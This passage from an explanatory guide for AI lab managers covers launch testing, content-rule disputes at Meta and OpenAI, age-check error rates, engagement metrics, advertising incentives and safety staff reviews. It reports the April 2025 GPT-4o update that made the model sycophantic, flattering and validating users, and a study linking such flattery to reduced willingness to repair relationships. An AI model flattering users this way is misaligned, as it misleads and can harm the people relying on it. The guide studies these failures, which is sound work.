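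For most launches, it is sensible to test during training, keep a minimum period for the tests that need the final model, and have an older version ready that has already passed. In the example, moving 10 days of tests into training and setting the minimum at 18 days would delay the launch by 5 days without cutting any planned work. With the older version ready, the lab might even keep June 29 for the event and release the new version later.

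None of this helps much if the executive who wants the early date can also waive the rule. A legal requirement would be harder to waive, and it would also apply to rivals, which addresses part of the competitive argument. In his November post, Amodei proposed requiring companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also proposed requiring testing by government agencies or licensed outside organizations, and letting the government block unsafe releases. Lifland supports these proposals but expects disputes over blocking decisions, because the science of measuring risks is still too weak to settle them.

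## Deciding whether to relax content rules

A lab can change what its model says without launching a new model, by rewriting the content policy, adjusting a filter or retraining the model slightly. Millions of users may notice within days. Disputes over content rules therefore continue between launches. Many start when customers complain that the model won't help them.

### How a lab writes and approves a rule

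Policy staff usually write the first draft. It has a general statement, such as "the model must not produce sexual content for minors", followed by examples. One example might say that the model should answer a 15-year-old who asks how contraception works but refuse if the same user asks it to play a boyfriend. The examples matter more than the general statement because the people who grade the model's answers use them to settle borderline cases, and engineers train the model on those grades.

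Other departments then review the draft. Lawyers look for legal risk, engineers check that they can turn the rule into training data and filters, and public policy staff consider how regulators would react. US Senator Markey (2025) noted in a letter to Meta's chief executive that the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had reportedly approved its chatbot standards. A product head can usually approve small changes, while the chief executive settles the controversial ones.

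Having so many reviewers is risky because each may answer only their own question. A lawyer can confirm that a rule is legal and an engineer that it is practical, while both assume someone else has asked whether it is a good idea.

The product team cites refused requests, complaints and canceled subscriptions. The safety team estimates the harm that the newly allowed answers would do and asks whether the lab can enforce the remaining limits. For example, a rule that allows erotica only for adults depends on the lab's ability to identify children.

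### The case for looser rules

Most people who run into a content rule have done nothing wrong. A nurse may need to know what dose of a drug is fatal, and a novelist may want help with a love scene. A refusal slows them down or leaves them without an answer, but the lab has no record of what happened next. Safety staff often complain that nobody sees the accidents they prevent, and product staff can make the same complaint about the help users don't get because of a strict rule.

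Suppose a lab receives 100,000 questions a week about drug doses, and 200 come from people who intend harm. Its strict rule refuses 90% of the harmful questions but also 40% of the harmless ones. A looser rule would refuse 70% of the harmful questions and 5% of the harmless ones. Each week, the looser rule would allow answers to about 35,000 more harmless questions and 40 more harmful ones, a ratio of more than 870 to 1.

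If the answers only repeat the leaflet in the box, the lab should probably relax the rule. If the questions were about making a nerve agent, 40 extra answers a week would be far too many. The two teams can agree on every number here and still disagree about how much a harmful answer adds to what the person could find elsewhere, so they should investigate that first.

Another argument for relaxing the rules is that adults should be free to decide what they read and write. Adults can legally buy erotic novels, and it is hard to explain why a writing tool should refuse to help with one. A strict rule may not protect users, who can switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards, and may mostly protect the lab from embarrassment.

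The argument supports adults' right to take risks with their own lives, but it doesn't cover children or sexual material about them. It is also less convincing when a product affects what its users want, as a companion chatbot might if a lonely person becomes attached to it.

*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) treats OpenAI's launch of a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026 as an admission that the company could make the chatbot less harmful for everyone and chose not to. That is too simple, because adults may find limits suited to teenagers insulting. But one of the teen version's limits is that it can't suggest it has personal feelings for the user. OpenAI could apply that rule to adults without depriving them of information, though some would miss having the chatbot pretend to have feelings for them.

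### Meta's companions and minors

Meta released its AI companions, chatbots with distinct personalities, in early 2024. The internal argument about them became public two years later through a lawsuit in which New Mexico accused Meta of failing to protect children. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described employees' emails and messages that the state had obtained.

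The staff were arguing about several rules at once, and the documents show a different disagreement on each.

One rule concerned adults who wanted romantic companions that were under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that creating and marketing such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". Zuckerberg seems to have agreed. An employee relayed his view in a message the next month that adults should not be able to use underage characters for romance.

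Another question was how sexual an adult's conversation with a companion could be. According to the summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". He thought the company should frame the subject around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

The most serious disagreement was about what minors themselves could do with the chatbots. The employee who relayed Zuckerberg's views said he wanted to block "explicit" conversations for at least younger teens. That left open whether older teens could have explicit conversations, and whether younger ones could have romantic conversations that weren't explicit. In March, two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that staff were working on romance chatbots that would be open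 to users under 18. One said that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had refused, citing a "Mark decision".

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also objected. He worried that sexual interactions could become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

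Meta says New Mexico misrepresented the documents. Its spokesperson Andy Stone accused the state's attorney general of "cherry-picking." He said even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit AIs not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage AIs for romance.

Stone's description matches the messages, but it doesn't address the complaints about parental controls or non-explicit romance. The state's account also has a weakness, because none of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg. His views come from a meeting summary and from employees reporting what others had told them. The documents are much better evidence of what the safety staff wanted than of exactly what he decided.

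#### The 200-page standards

In August 2025, before any of this was public, Reuters reported on Meta's *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of about 200 pages on acceptable and unacceptable chatbot behavior. The document said it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta said it had approved this in error and was changing its policies. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a Meta representative also said the passages were hypotheticals rather than policy, and that the company had removed them.

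Calling the examples hypothetical is a poor defense, because people learn what to do from the examples in such a document. The claim of an error is more believable, because a reviewer can miss a sentence in 200 pages. But the March 2024 messages suggest that some staff were deliberately building romance chatbots for minors, which makes a mistake less likely. The messages don't show who wrote the sentence or why. Markey asked Meta how it added examples to the document and who approved them, and managers should ask the same about their own rules.

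#### Withdrawal and the court's decision

Meta announced parental controls in October 2025. From early 2026, parents would be able to turn off teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, but not Meta's general AI assistant, Fortune (2025) reported. In January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. The pause also covered users who said they were adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology classified as teens, according to Meta's *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025), a post the company later updated. Oreskovic (2026) noted in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* that the New Mexico trial was due to start within days.

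In 2025, Meta promised the kind of control that its staff said they had fought for in early 2024. By October 2026, it was also letting parents see which topics their children had raised with the Meta AI app, though not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

Meta lost both phases of the trial. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August, the judge ruled that Meta had helped create a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people's mental health problems. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) also requires Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions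 with its chatbots. Adults may not use the chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor.

Nearly all of the case was about Facebook and Instagram, so a safety lead shouldn't present the total of $942 million as the price of a bad chatbot rule. Chatbots take up only a few paragraphs of the judgment, but those paragraphs are worth reading before writing a content policy. The judge noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers often get around its age checks, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" when they didn't use the chatbots as intended. He concluded that companies should expect such misuse.

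The ruling may not last. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, reported that Meta would appeal, that the measures would apply only in New Mexico, and that Meta had no deadline for introducing them. Techdirt's *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta’s New Product Manager* (2026) called Meta terrible but objected to a judge designing its products. Later in August, Meta announced a separate agreement with 51 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia on protecting teenagers.

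### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced in a post that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He wanted it to "treat adult users like adults", according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. When the post drew more attention than he expected, he said erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom. OpenAI planned to launch the feature, soon known as "adult mode", in the first quarter of 2026. It would probably offer only text, since Altman had ruled out AI-generated pornography.

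OpenAI may have been motivated by money as well as principle. TechSpot pointed out that the company expected to lose billions of dollars in 2026 and that the adult entertainment industry was worth close to $200 billion. Revenue is a legitimate reason to consider a feature, but a product head who relies on it should say so, because showing that adults will pay for a feature requires different evidence from showing that they want the freedom to use it.

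Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was among those who objected. Her team developed the rules and safeguards for how people could use OpenAI's products. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that she told colleagues she opposed the plan. She also thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company couldn't keep adult material away from teenagers well enough. According to TechSpot, an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the release.

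OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised there.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed her. She had opposed the feature before she lost her job, but the timing alone doesn't show whether the two were connected, and the evidence behind the discrimination complaint isn't public. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her objections held up fairly well.

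#### What became of the feature

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, attributed the decision to pushback from staff, investors, and advisors. According to Thurrott, critics feared that the chatbot would encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content.

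The age checks were a particular problem, with error rates that *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) described as unacceptable. *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's incident database, said that failures could have let millions of minors reach explicit material.

OpenAI gave other reasons. It told reporters that it was concentrating on other products, a reason it had also given for closing its video app Sora (TechSpot). It also wanted to research the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on the product, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). These reasons are compatible with the reported pushback, so it is hard to say how much the safety objections achieved by themselves. The staff who opposed the feature also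 had support from investors, which safety teams usually lack.

The feature still had no launch date in September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained in force.

xAI's Grok was the obvious rival. TechSpot describes it as famous for its "Spicy" mode and looser guardrails, so a product head could point to it as proof that adults have somewhere else to go. A safety lead could point to what happened next, because people used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, as Thurrott notes. Much less is publicly known about how xAI's safety staff responded to the looser rules, or whether anyone overruled them. The case therefore tells a manager more about what can go wrong than about how to settle the dispute.

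### What a 5% error means

Labs usually estimate a user's age from behavior, such as what the person writes about, and ask for identification when they are unsure. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users under 18, and the age check mistakes 5% of them for adults. That gives 500,000 minors access to the adult mode, and if one in ten uses it, 50,000 children will have sexual conversations with the chatbot.

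A product head might make the same system sound much better by calling it "95% accurate", but overall accuracy is misleading here because most users are adults. A check that called everyone an adult would be right about 91% of the time and would let in all 10 million minors. A better measure is the error rate among minors, preferably broken down by age, since mistaking a 12-year-old for an adult is more serious than mistaking a 17-year-old for one.

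The lab can make the check stricter, but then it will mistake more adults for minors. Suppose the first version misjudges 5% of adults, and a fifth of those adults refuse to show identification. A stricter version cuts the error rate among minors to 1% but raises it among adults to 15%.

| | First version | Stricter version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minors let in | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults asked for identification | 5 million | 15 million |
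| Adults who refuse and lose access | 1 million | 3 million |

The stricter check keeps out 400,000 more minors but also 2 million more adults, or five adults for each minor. Many people would accept that tradeoff for erotica, which adults can easily find elsewhere, but they might not for frank advice about sexual health. A lab therefore shouldn't put both behind the same check.

Real results could be worse than the test suggests, because teenagers try again. If each minor made three attempts and every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, about 14% would get in, or 1.4 million. The attempts wouldn't be independent, though. Someone who writes like a 13-year-old will probably do so on a new account too, which would lower the total, but friends also tell each other what works, which would raise it.

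Asking every user of the adult mode for identification would keep out more minors. It would also give the lab a list of named people and their sexual interests, which would be very damaging if it leaked.

The choice of method also depends on age. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found that people near 18 can often prove their age with a driver's license or passport, but those near 13 usually lack such documents. Federal privacy law also limits the data that companies can collect from children under 13, including data they could use to train better age-prediction models. An adults-only rule is therefore easier to enforce than a minimum age of 13, though still not easy.

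### Three ways to decide

If teams at a lab can't agree on whether to loosen a rule, the lab can try the looser rule on a small group of users, restrict it by age, or have an executive accept the risk in writing.

#### A staged trial

The lab might offer adult mode for two months to 50,000 adults who have shown identification. It would decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as more than 2% of users reporting that they had withdrawn from friends or family. This is a good way to learn about common problems. It could also provide some of the research on attachment that OpenAI said it wanted, although two months may be too short for the worst cases to develop.

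Trials can easily miss rare harms. If the feature led to one medical emergency a month for every 100,000 users, the trial would produce one on average, with a 37% chance of none. The same rate among 20 million users would mean 200 emergencies a month. A trial limited to adults with identification also can't show whether the age check keeps children out. The lab has to test that separately, on accounts whose owners' ages it already knows.

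#### An age limit

An age limit lets a lab give adults more freedom without changing the rules for children. OpenAI took a related approach in August 2026, when it introduced a stricter version of ChatGPT for teens. The company said it would try to enroll all young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*).

Even users whom the system classifies correctly may still be unsafe. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called the teen version an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A lab that relies on an age limit therefore has to test both the age check and the version that children get. An age limit also doesn't address content that would be wrong for users of any age, such as the underage romantic characters that Sinha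 objected to, so the lab has to ban that content for everyone.

#### A written risk acceptance

With this method, the executive who wants the looser rule signs a short statement of the expected harm and the reasons for accepting it. For adult mode, the statement might read: "We expect up to 500,000 minors to pass the age check and 50,000 to use the feature. The head of child safety recommends waiting for a better check. I have decided to launch in Canada only, and will withdraw the feature if an audit on June 1 finds an error rate above 5%."

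Few executives would enjoy signing that, which is partly why it is useful. An executive who is unwilling to sign below the number has probably found a reason to reconsider the decision. Signing also prevents the confusion that arose at Meta, where employees passed along a "Mark decision" and, two years later, a state and the company were still arguing in court about what Zuckerberg had decided.

Lawyers may object that the statement could become evidence in a lawsuit, but so could the staff's emails, as happened to Meta. Without a statement, the record would contain the staff's warnings but not the executive's reasons for going ahead. The main weakness is that signing a statement doesn't reduce the harm. An executive who faces no consequences for being wrong can keep signing statements, so somebody with authority over that executive should read them.

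The choice among these methods should depend on who could be hurt and whether the lab can undo the harm. A trial is probably enough for the drug-dose rule, because the lab can count the bad answers and restore the old rule within a day. Adult mode needs all three methods. The lab should first measure the age check's error rate among minors, then run the trial with verified adults, and ask for the executive's signature only after both results are in. If the executive signs first, the staff running the tests will know which result the company wants.

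## Deciding whether to ship changes that increase use

Many changes that bring users back affect how a chatbot talks rather than what it may talk about. For example, it might praise people more, remember their last conversation or end each answer with a question. Content rules usually don't forbid such changes, so the product team can ship them unless somebody objects.

The team judges such a change mainly by how much people use the product, measured by an engagement metric such as the share of users who return the next day. It runs an A/B test, giving the old version to one random group of users and the new version to another, and compares the results. Some employees also try the new version themselves. The decision is hard when the metric improves but these employees are uneasy.

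### Why the metric usually wins

Suppose each group has a million users. The next day, 40.0% of users with the old version return, compared with 40.5% of those with the new one. With groups this large, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.07 percentage points (the standard error). The actual difference is about seven times that, so it is almost certainly real.

Of the 20 employees who tried the new version, 6 say something about it is off. If the lab asked thousands of similar testers, between 12% and 54% could agree (a 95% confidence interval). The product head can therefore say that the gain is certain, while nobody knows whether most testers would mind the change. In a product with 500 million users, a gain of half a percentage point means 2.5 million more people come back the next day.

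This argument is weak because the return rate doesn't measure harm. The rate could rise to 40.5% because the new version gives better answers, or because it tells people they were right to quarrel with their families. Testing ten million users would make the figure more precise but wouldn't help anyone tell these explanations apart. The testers' evidence is vague, but it is the only evidence available about harm. The testers also have to argue against a forecast of new users, often in a company that rewards people for shipping.

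### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, so that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and launched the update.

For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them. During reinforcement learning, they use several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

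The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users score them 5 and 9 respectively. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5.

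OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results:

- Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused mostly on harm by malicious users.
- The A/B test suggested that the small number of users who tried the update liked it.
- Some of the experts who chatted with the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks" said it felt slightly off.

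OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the launch evaluations measured it. The company says it had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because users had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to an overemphasis on short-term feedback. A few days later, the company promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics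 like A/B testing look good".

It is hard to tell how well OpenAI has kept that promise. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company hadn't published technical details of its fixes or had them independently verified. It was also unclear who had approved the update. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra followed poor evaluation results, so it doesn't show what would happen if the scores were good and only the testers objected.

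#### What employees said about the warnings

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published that November, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that the update, known internally as HH, had beaten several other candidates in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

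The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion stayed on Slack and nobody raised it formally when the company decided on the launch. But if the decision-makers knew what the channel was about, OpenAI had identified the specific problem and only needed to measure it, which it could have done before launching. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

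The rollback also fixed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to GG, its late March version, to keep that version's gains in math, science and coding. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had written were too sycophantic.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized, and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis or what would have happened without it. HH was available for only a few days, so most of the cases probably involved other versions.

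### Growth targets after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% might be unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

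In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees, he told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Altman went further in December with a "code red", which delayed other projects, including advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). His memo asked for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025). These signals included users' choices between pairs of answers, which OpenAI had used heavily to train GPT-4o. One person who worked on the model said this training had produced a "wow" increase in daily users. Some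 staff had warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe.

OpenAI said it had changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and balanced that feedback with expert review. It missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

A growth target doesn't have to make a product worse. Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, wanted to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable, which would also bring people back. The danger is in setting a target for use but none for harm, because a team that is 1% short in December will find it easier to make ChatGPT flatter users than to make it faster. The memo had other goals besides the 5% growth target, and some of them may have covered safety.

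### The case for trusting users

People usually return to a product because it helps them, and they know more about their own needs than 20 employees do. Turley said some colleagues objected when OpenAI began tracking use in early 2023, asking why it mattered whether people used the product. A lab with that attitude could spend years building impressive demonstrations that help nobody.

Staff also misjudge what is harmful. In 2024, outside testers of ChatGPT's humanlike voice told it "I'll miss you". OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then began studying users' emotional well-being, surveying more than 4,000 users and following 981 people for a month. To the researchers' surprise, voice made no difference to well-being. If OpenAI had withdrawn the voice because of the testers' remarks alone, it would have taken away a feature people liked without protecting them.

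A model with real faults can still matter a great deal to its users. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over the model's retirement in February 2026. OpenAI officials said internally that they were retiring it partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain.

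But the study with MIT also found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. It does mean that a lab can't treat more use as evidence that its product improves people's lives.

#### Flattery measured against use

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured users' preferences and a possible harm in the same two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's response. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got an AI that took their side and others got one that didn't.

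| Effect of the AI that took the user's side | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Stated likelihood of using the AI again | 13% higher | 13% higher |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |

An A/B test that recorded only the measures in the first two rows would favor the flattering model. But the experiments may exaggerate the effect. In the second one, the researchers told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked the scolding more than they liked the flattery, and a balanced chatbot might have done better. The researchers also measured whether people intended to come back or apologize, rather than whether they did.

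### Advertising in ChatGPT

On February 9, 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT with U.S. adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years helping to guide the company's safety policies and how it built and priced models, resigned the same day. She explained her decision in a New York Times essay (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Hitzig didn't think ads were wrong in themselves. She wrote that AI is expensive and ads "can be a critical source of revenue", as Futurism quotes her. She worried that advertising could exploit the "archive of human candor" people had created by telling ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. She expected OpenAI's promises to weaken over time because the business would create "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

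OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) had already made those promises, saying that ads would not influence answers and advertisers would not see conversations. OpenAI also said it did "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and would always offer a paid version without ads. It argued that ads would let people who can't pay use better models with fewer limits. This is a real benefit, especially in poorer countries.

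OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company chooses ads based on the conversation's topic, past chats and earlier responses to ads. OpenAI excludes users it believes are under 18 and keeps ads away from subjects such as health and politics. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* questions whether a model can recognize every sensitive conversation. For example, a request for a diet plan could come from someone with an eating disorder.

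A hypothetical example illustrates Hitzig's point about incentives. Suppose a lab has 100 million free users and each answer costs it 0.2 cents. If a friendlier model leads each user to send two more messages a day, the lab spends an extra $400,000 a day. If the lab then puts a 5-cent ad after one answer in ten, each answer earns 0.5 cents on average. The extra messages now bring in $600,000 a day more than they cost, so the lab profits from longer conversations.

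Still, advertising can't have caused the GPT-4o incident, which happened nine months before the test. Labs without ads also want growth, to win subscribers and impress investors. The public evidence also doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promises. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a design in which one system chooses the ads and another writes the answers. This makes an advertiser less likely to be able to change a particular answer, but the company could still train the next model to encourage longer chats.

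The promise about time spent is also narrow, because a company could keep it while trying to get people to return more often, which was the aim of the 5% target.

In March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures. Trust is a weak test here because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering AI more. A better test would be to ask the model for product recommendations thousands of times and check whether it recommends companies more often after they start advertising.

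The promises will be harder to keep as more money depends on the ads. By August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI reported a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. But in *OpenAI gains 7 Asian markets for ChatGPT ads, passing 60 countries*, Rijo (2026) found that the wording of the assurance about answers had barely changed since May.

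### Making the two kinds of evidence comparable

A safety team rarely wins an argument when it has only an intuition and the other side has data, so it should quantify its concerns where it can.

#### Measure harm in the same test

The lab in the first example could have a classifier check 50,000 conversations about personal decisions from each group. If the old model endorses a harmful plan in 4.0% of them and the new one in 5.0%, the difference is between seven and eight standard errors, which makes the evidence of harm as strong as the evidence that people return more.

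Detecting rare harms requires much larger groups. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of a crisis with the old version, and the new one raises this by a fifth. With a million users in each group, the lab would see about 700 cases and 840, a difference of 3.6 standard errors. With 50,000 in each, it would see 35 and 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lab should therefore base the size of the trial on the rarest harm it needs to detect. A larger trial exposes more people to the new version, so the lab should first run tests that expose fewer people.

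Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A lab can run its old and new models on the same posts before releasing an update.

#### Run some trials for longer

People may enjoy flattery for a week and then tire of it, or they may slowly come to depend on it. A two-week test would miss both. Waiting six months before every launch is impractical, but the lab can launch after two weeks and keep 1% of users on the old version for six months. If the two groups start to differ in, say, how often people mention seeing friends, the lab can withdraw the update. This approach is suitable only for harms that the lab can reverse.

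#### Fix the thresholds beforehand

Before the test, the safety and product teams could agree to launch the new model only if it endorses harmful plans at most 4.2% of the time. Without that agreement, a product head who sees a result of 5.0% and a record share of users returning will be tempted to treat 5.0% as close enough.

The limit should apply to the total increase since a fixed older version. If the lab instead allows each update to add 0.2 points to the previous version's rate, five updates can take the rate from 4.0% to 5.0% without breaking the rule. OpenAI's return from HH to GG shows the same danger, because GG was already too sycophantic.

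#### Answer each warning in writing

A tester who feels uneasy about a change should write down what seems wrong and attach a conversation. The product head then has two days to reply with a fix, a test or a reason for going ahead. For example, a tester might write, "It called three terrible business plans brilliant." The product head could reply, "We gave both versions 500 bad plans. The old one praised 12% and the new one 31%. We will reduce the weight on user ratings and test again."

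Some warnings will turn out to be wrong, and the lab can use the written record to find out how many. Suppose at least a quarter of the testers objected to 8 of the last 20 updates, and 3 of those 8 later caused serious complaints, compared with 1 of the other 12. The updates that worried the testers were then more than four times as likely to cause serious complaints. The sample is small, but it gives the product head a reason to delay the next update that worries them. If the two rates are equal after 50 updates, the safety team should stop asking for delays based only on these testers' objections.

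The lab should keep its human testers even after it has good measurements. Once engineers know that a classifier counts excessive praise, they may train a model that flatters people in ways the classifier misses. Georgetown Law reports that experts worry about this kind of subtle sycophancy, and a tester chatting with the model may notice it first.

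## Reviewing and promoting safety staff

A tester who persuades a product team to drop a harmful update still has to explain at their next performance review what they achieved that year. The review affects their pay and rank, and their rank affects how seriously colleagues take their next warning. If safety staff are rarely promoted, they end up arguing with people senior to them.

Companies differ in the details, but a review at a large technology company usually goes roughly like this:

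1. The employee and their manager agree on goals for the next six or twelve months, such as launching a feature by June.
2. At the end of the period, the employee describes their results and gives evidence of their impact. Colleagues comment on their work.
3. The manager proposes a rating. Managers from several teams then compare their ratings, so that a good one means about the same everywhere. The company often limits the number of top ratings.
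4. If the employee is up for promotion, a committee of senior staff reads the file and decides. Most of its members may never have worked with the candidate.

### Where safety work disappears

Two engineers at the lab with the shopping agent are up for promotion. One built the payment feature and can report that it earns $400,000 a day. The other spent 20 days testing whether a fraudulent web page could trick the agent and found nothing, as 19 out of 20 such testers do. The committee sees that the first engineer brought in new revenue and that the second caused a delay that cost $8 million.

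Even a tester who finds a flaw can point only to a loss that never happened, which the committee can't check.

Setting the right goal in advance is also difficult. A goal such as "no serious incidents this year" mostly rewards luck. If excellent work cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 4% to 2%, an excellent safety lead meets the goal 98% of the time and a mediocre one 96% of the time.

Comparing staff across teams can put the tester at a further disadvantage. The product manager whose launch was delayed may be among the colleagues who comment on the tester's work. The tester's manager then has to compete for a few top ratings with managers who can cite sales figures.

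The delay counts against the product manager too, because the goal was to launch by June. Product managers know this when they decide whether to ask for a test, so a performance review due in December can affect a safety decision in May.

### A worker with two tasks

Economists have studied this problem in other jobs for decades. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Such pay may get teachers to work harder on basic skills, but they may also spend less effort on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. It can also encourage cheating. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

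Their model has one worker with two tasks. The company can measure the first task, though not perfectly, and can't measure the second at all. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured work. In a simple case, the bonus rate that is best for the company and the worker together is

(*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rv*(1 − *k*²))

For an engineer who ships features and also checks them for dangerous flaws, the symbols mean the following:

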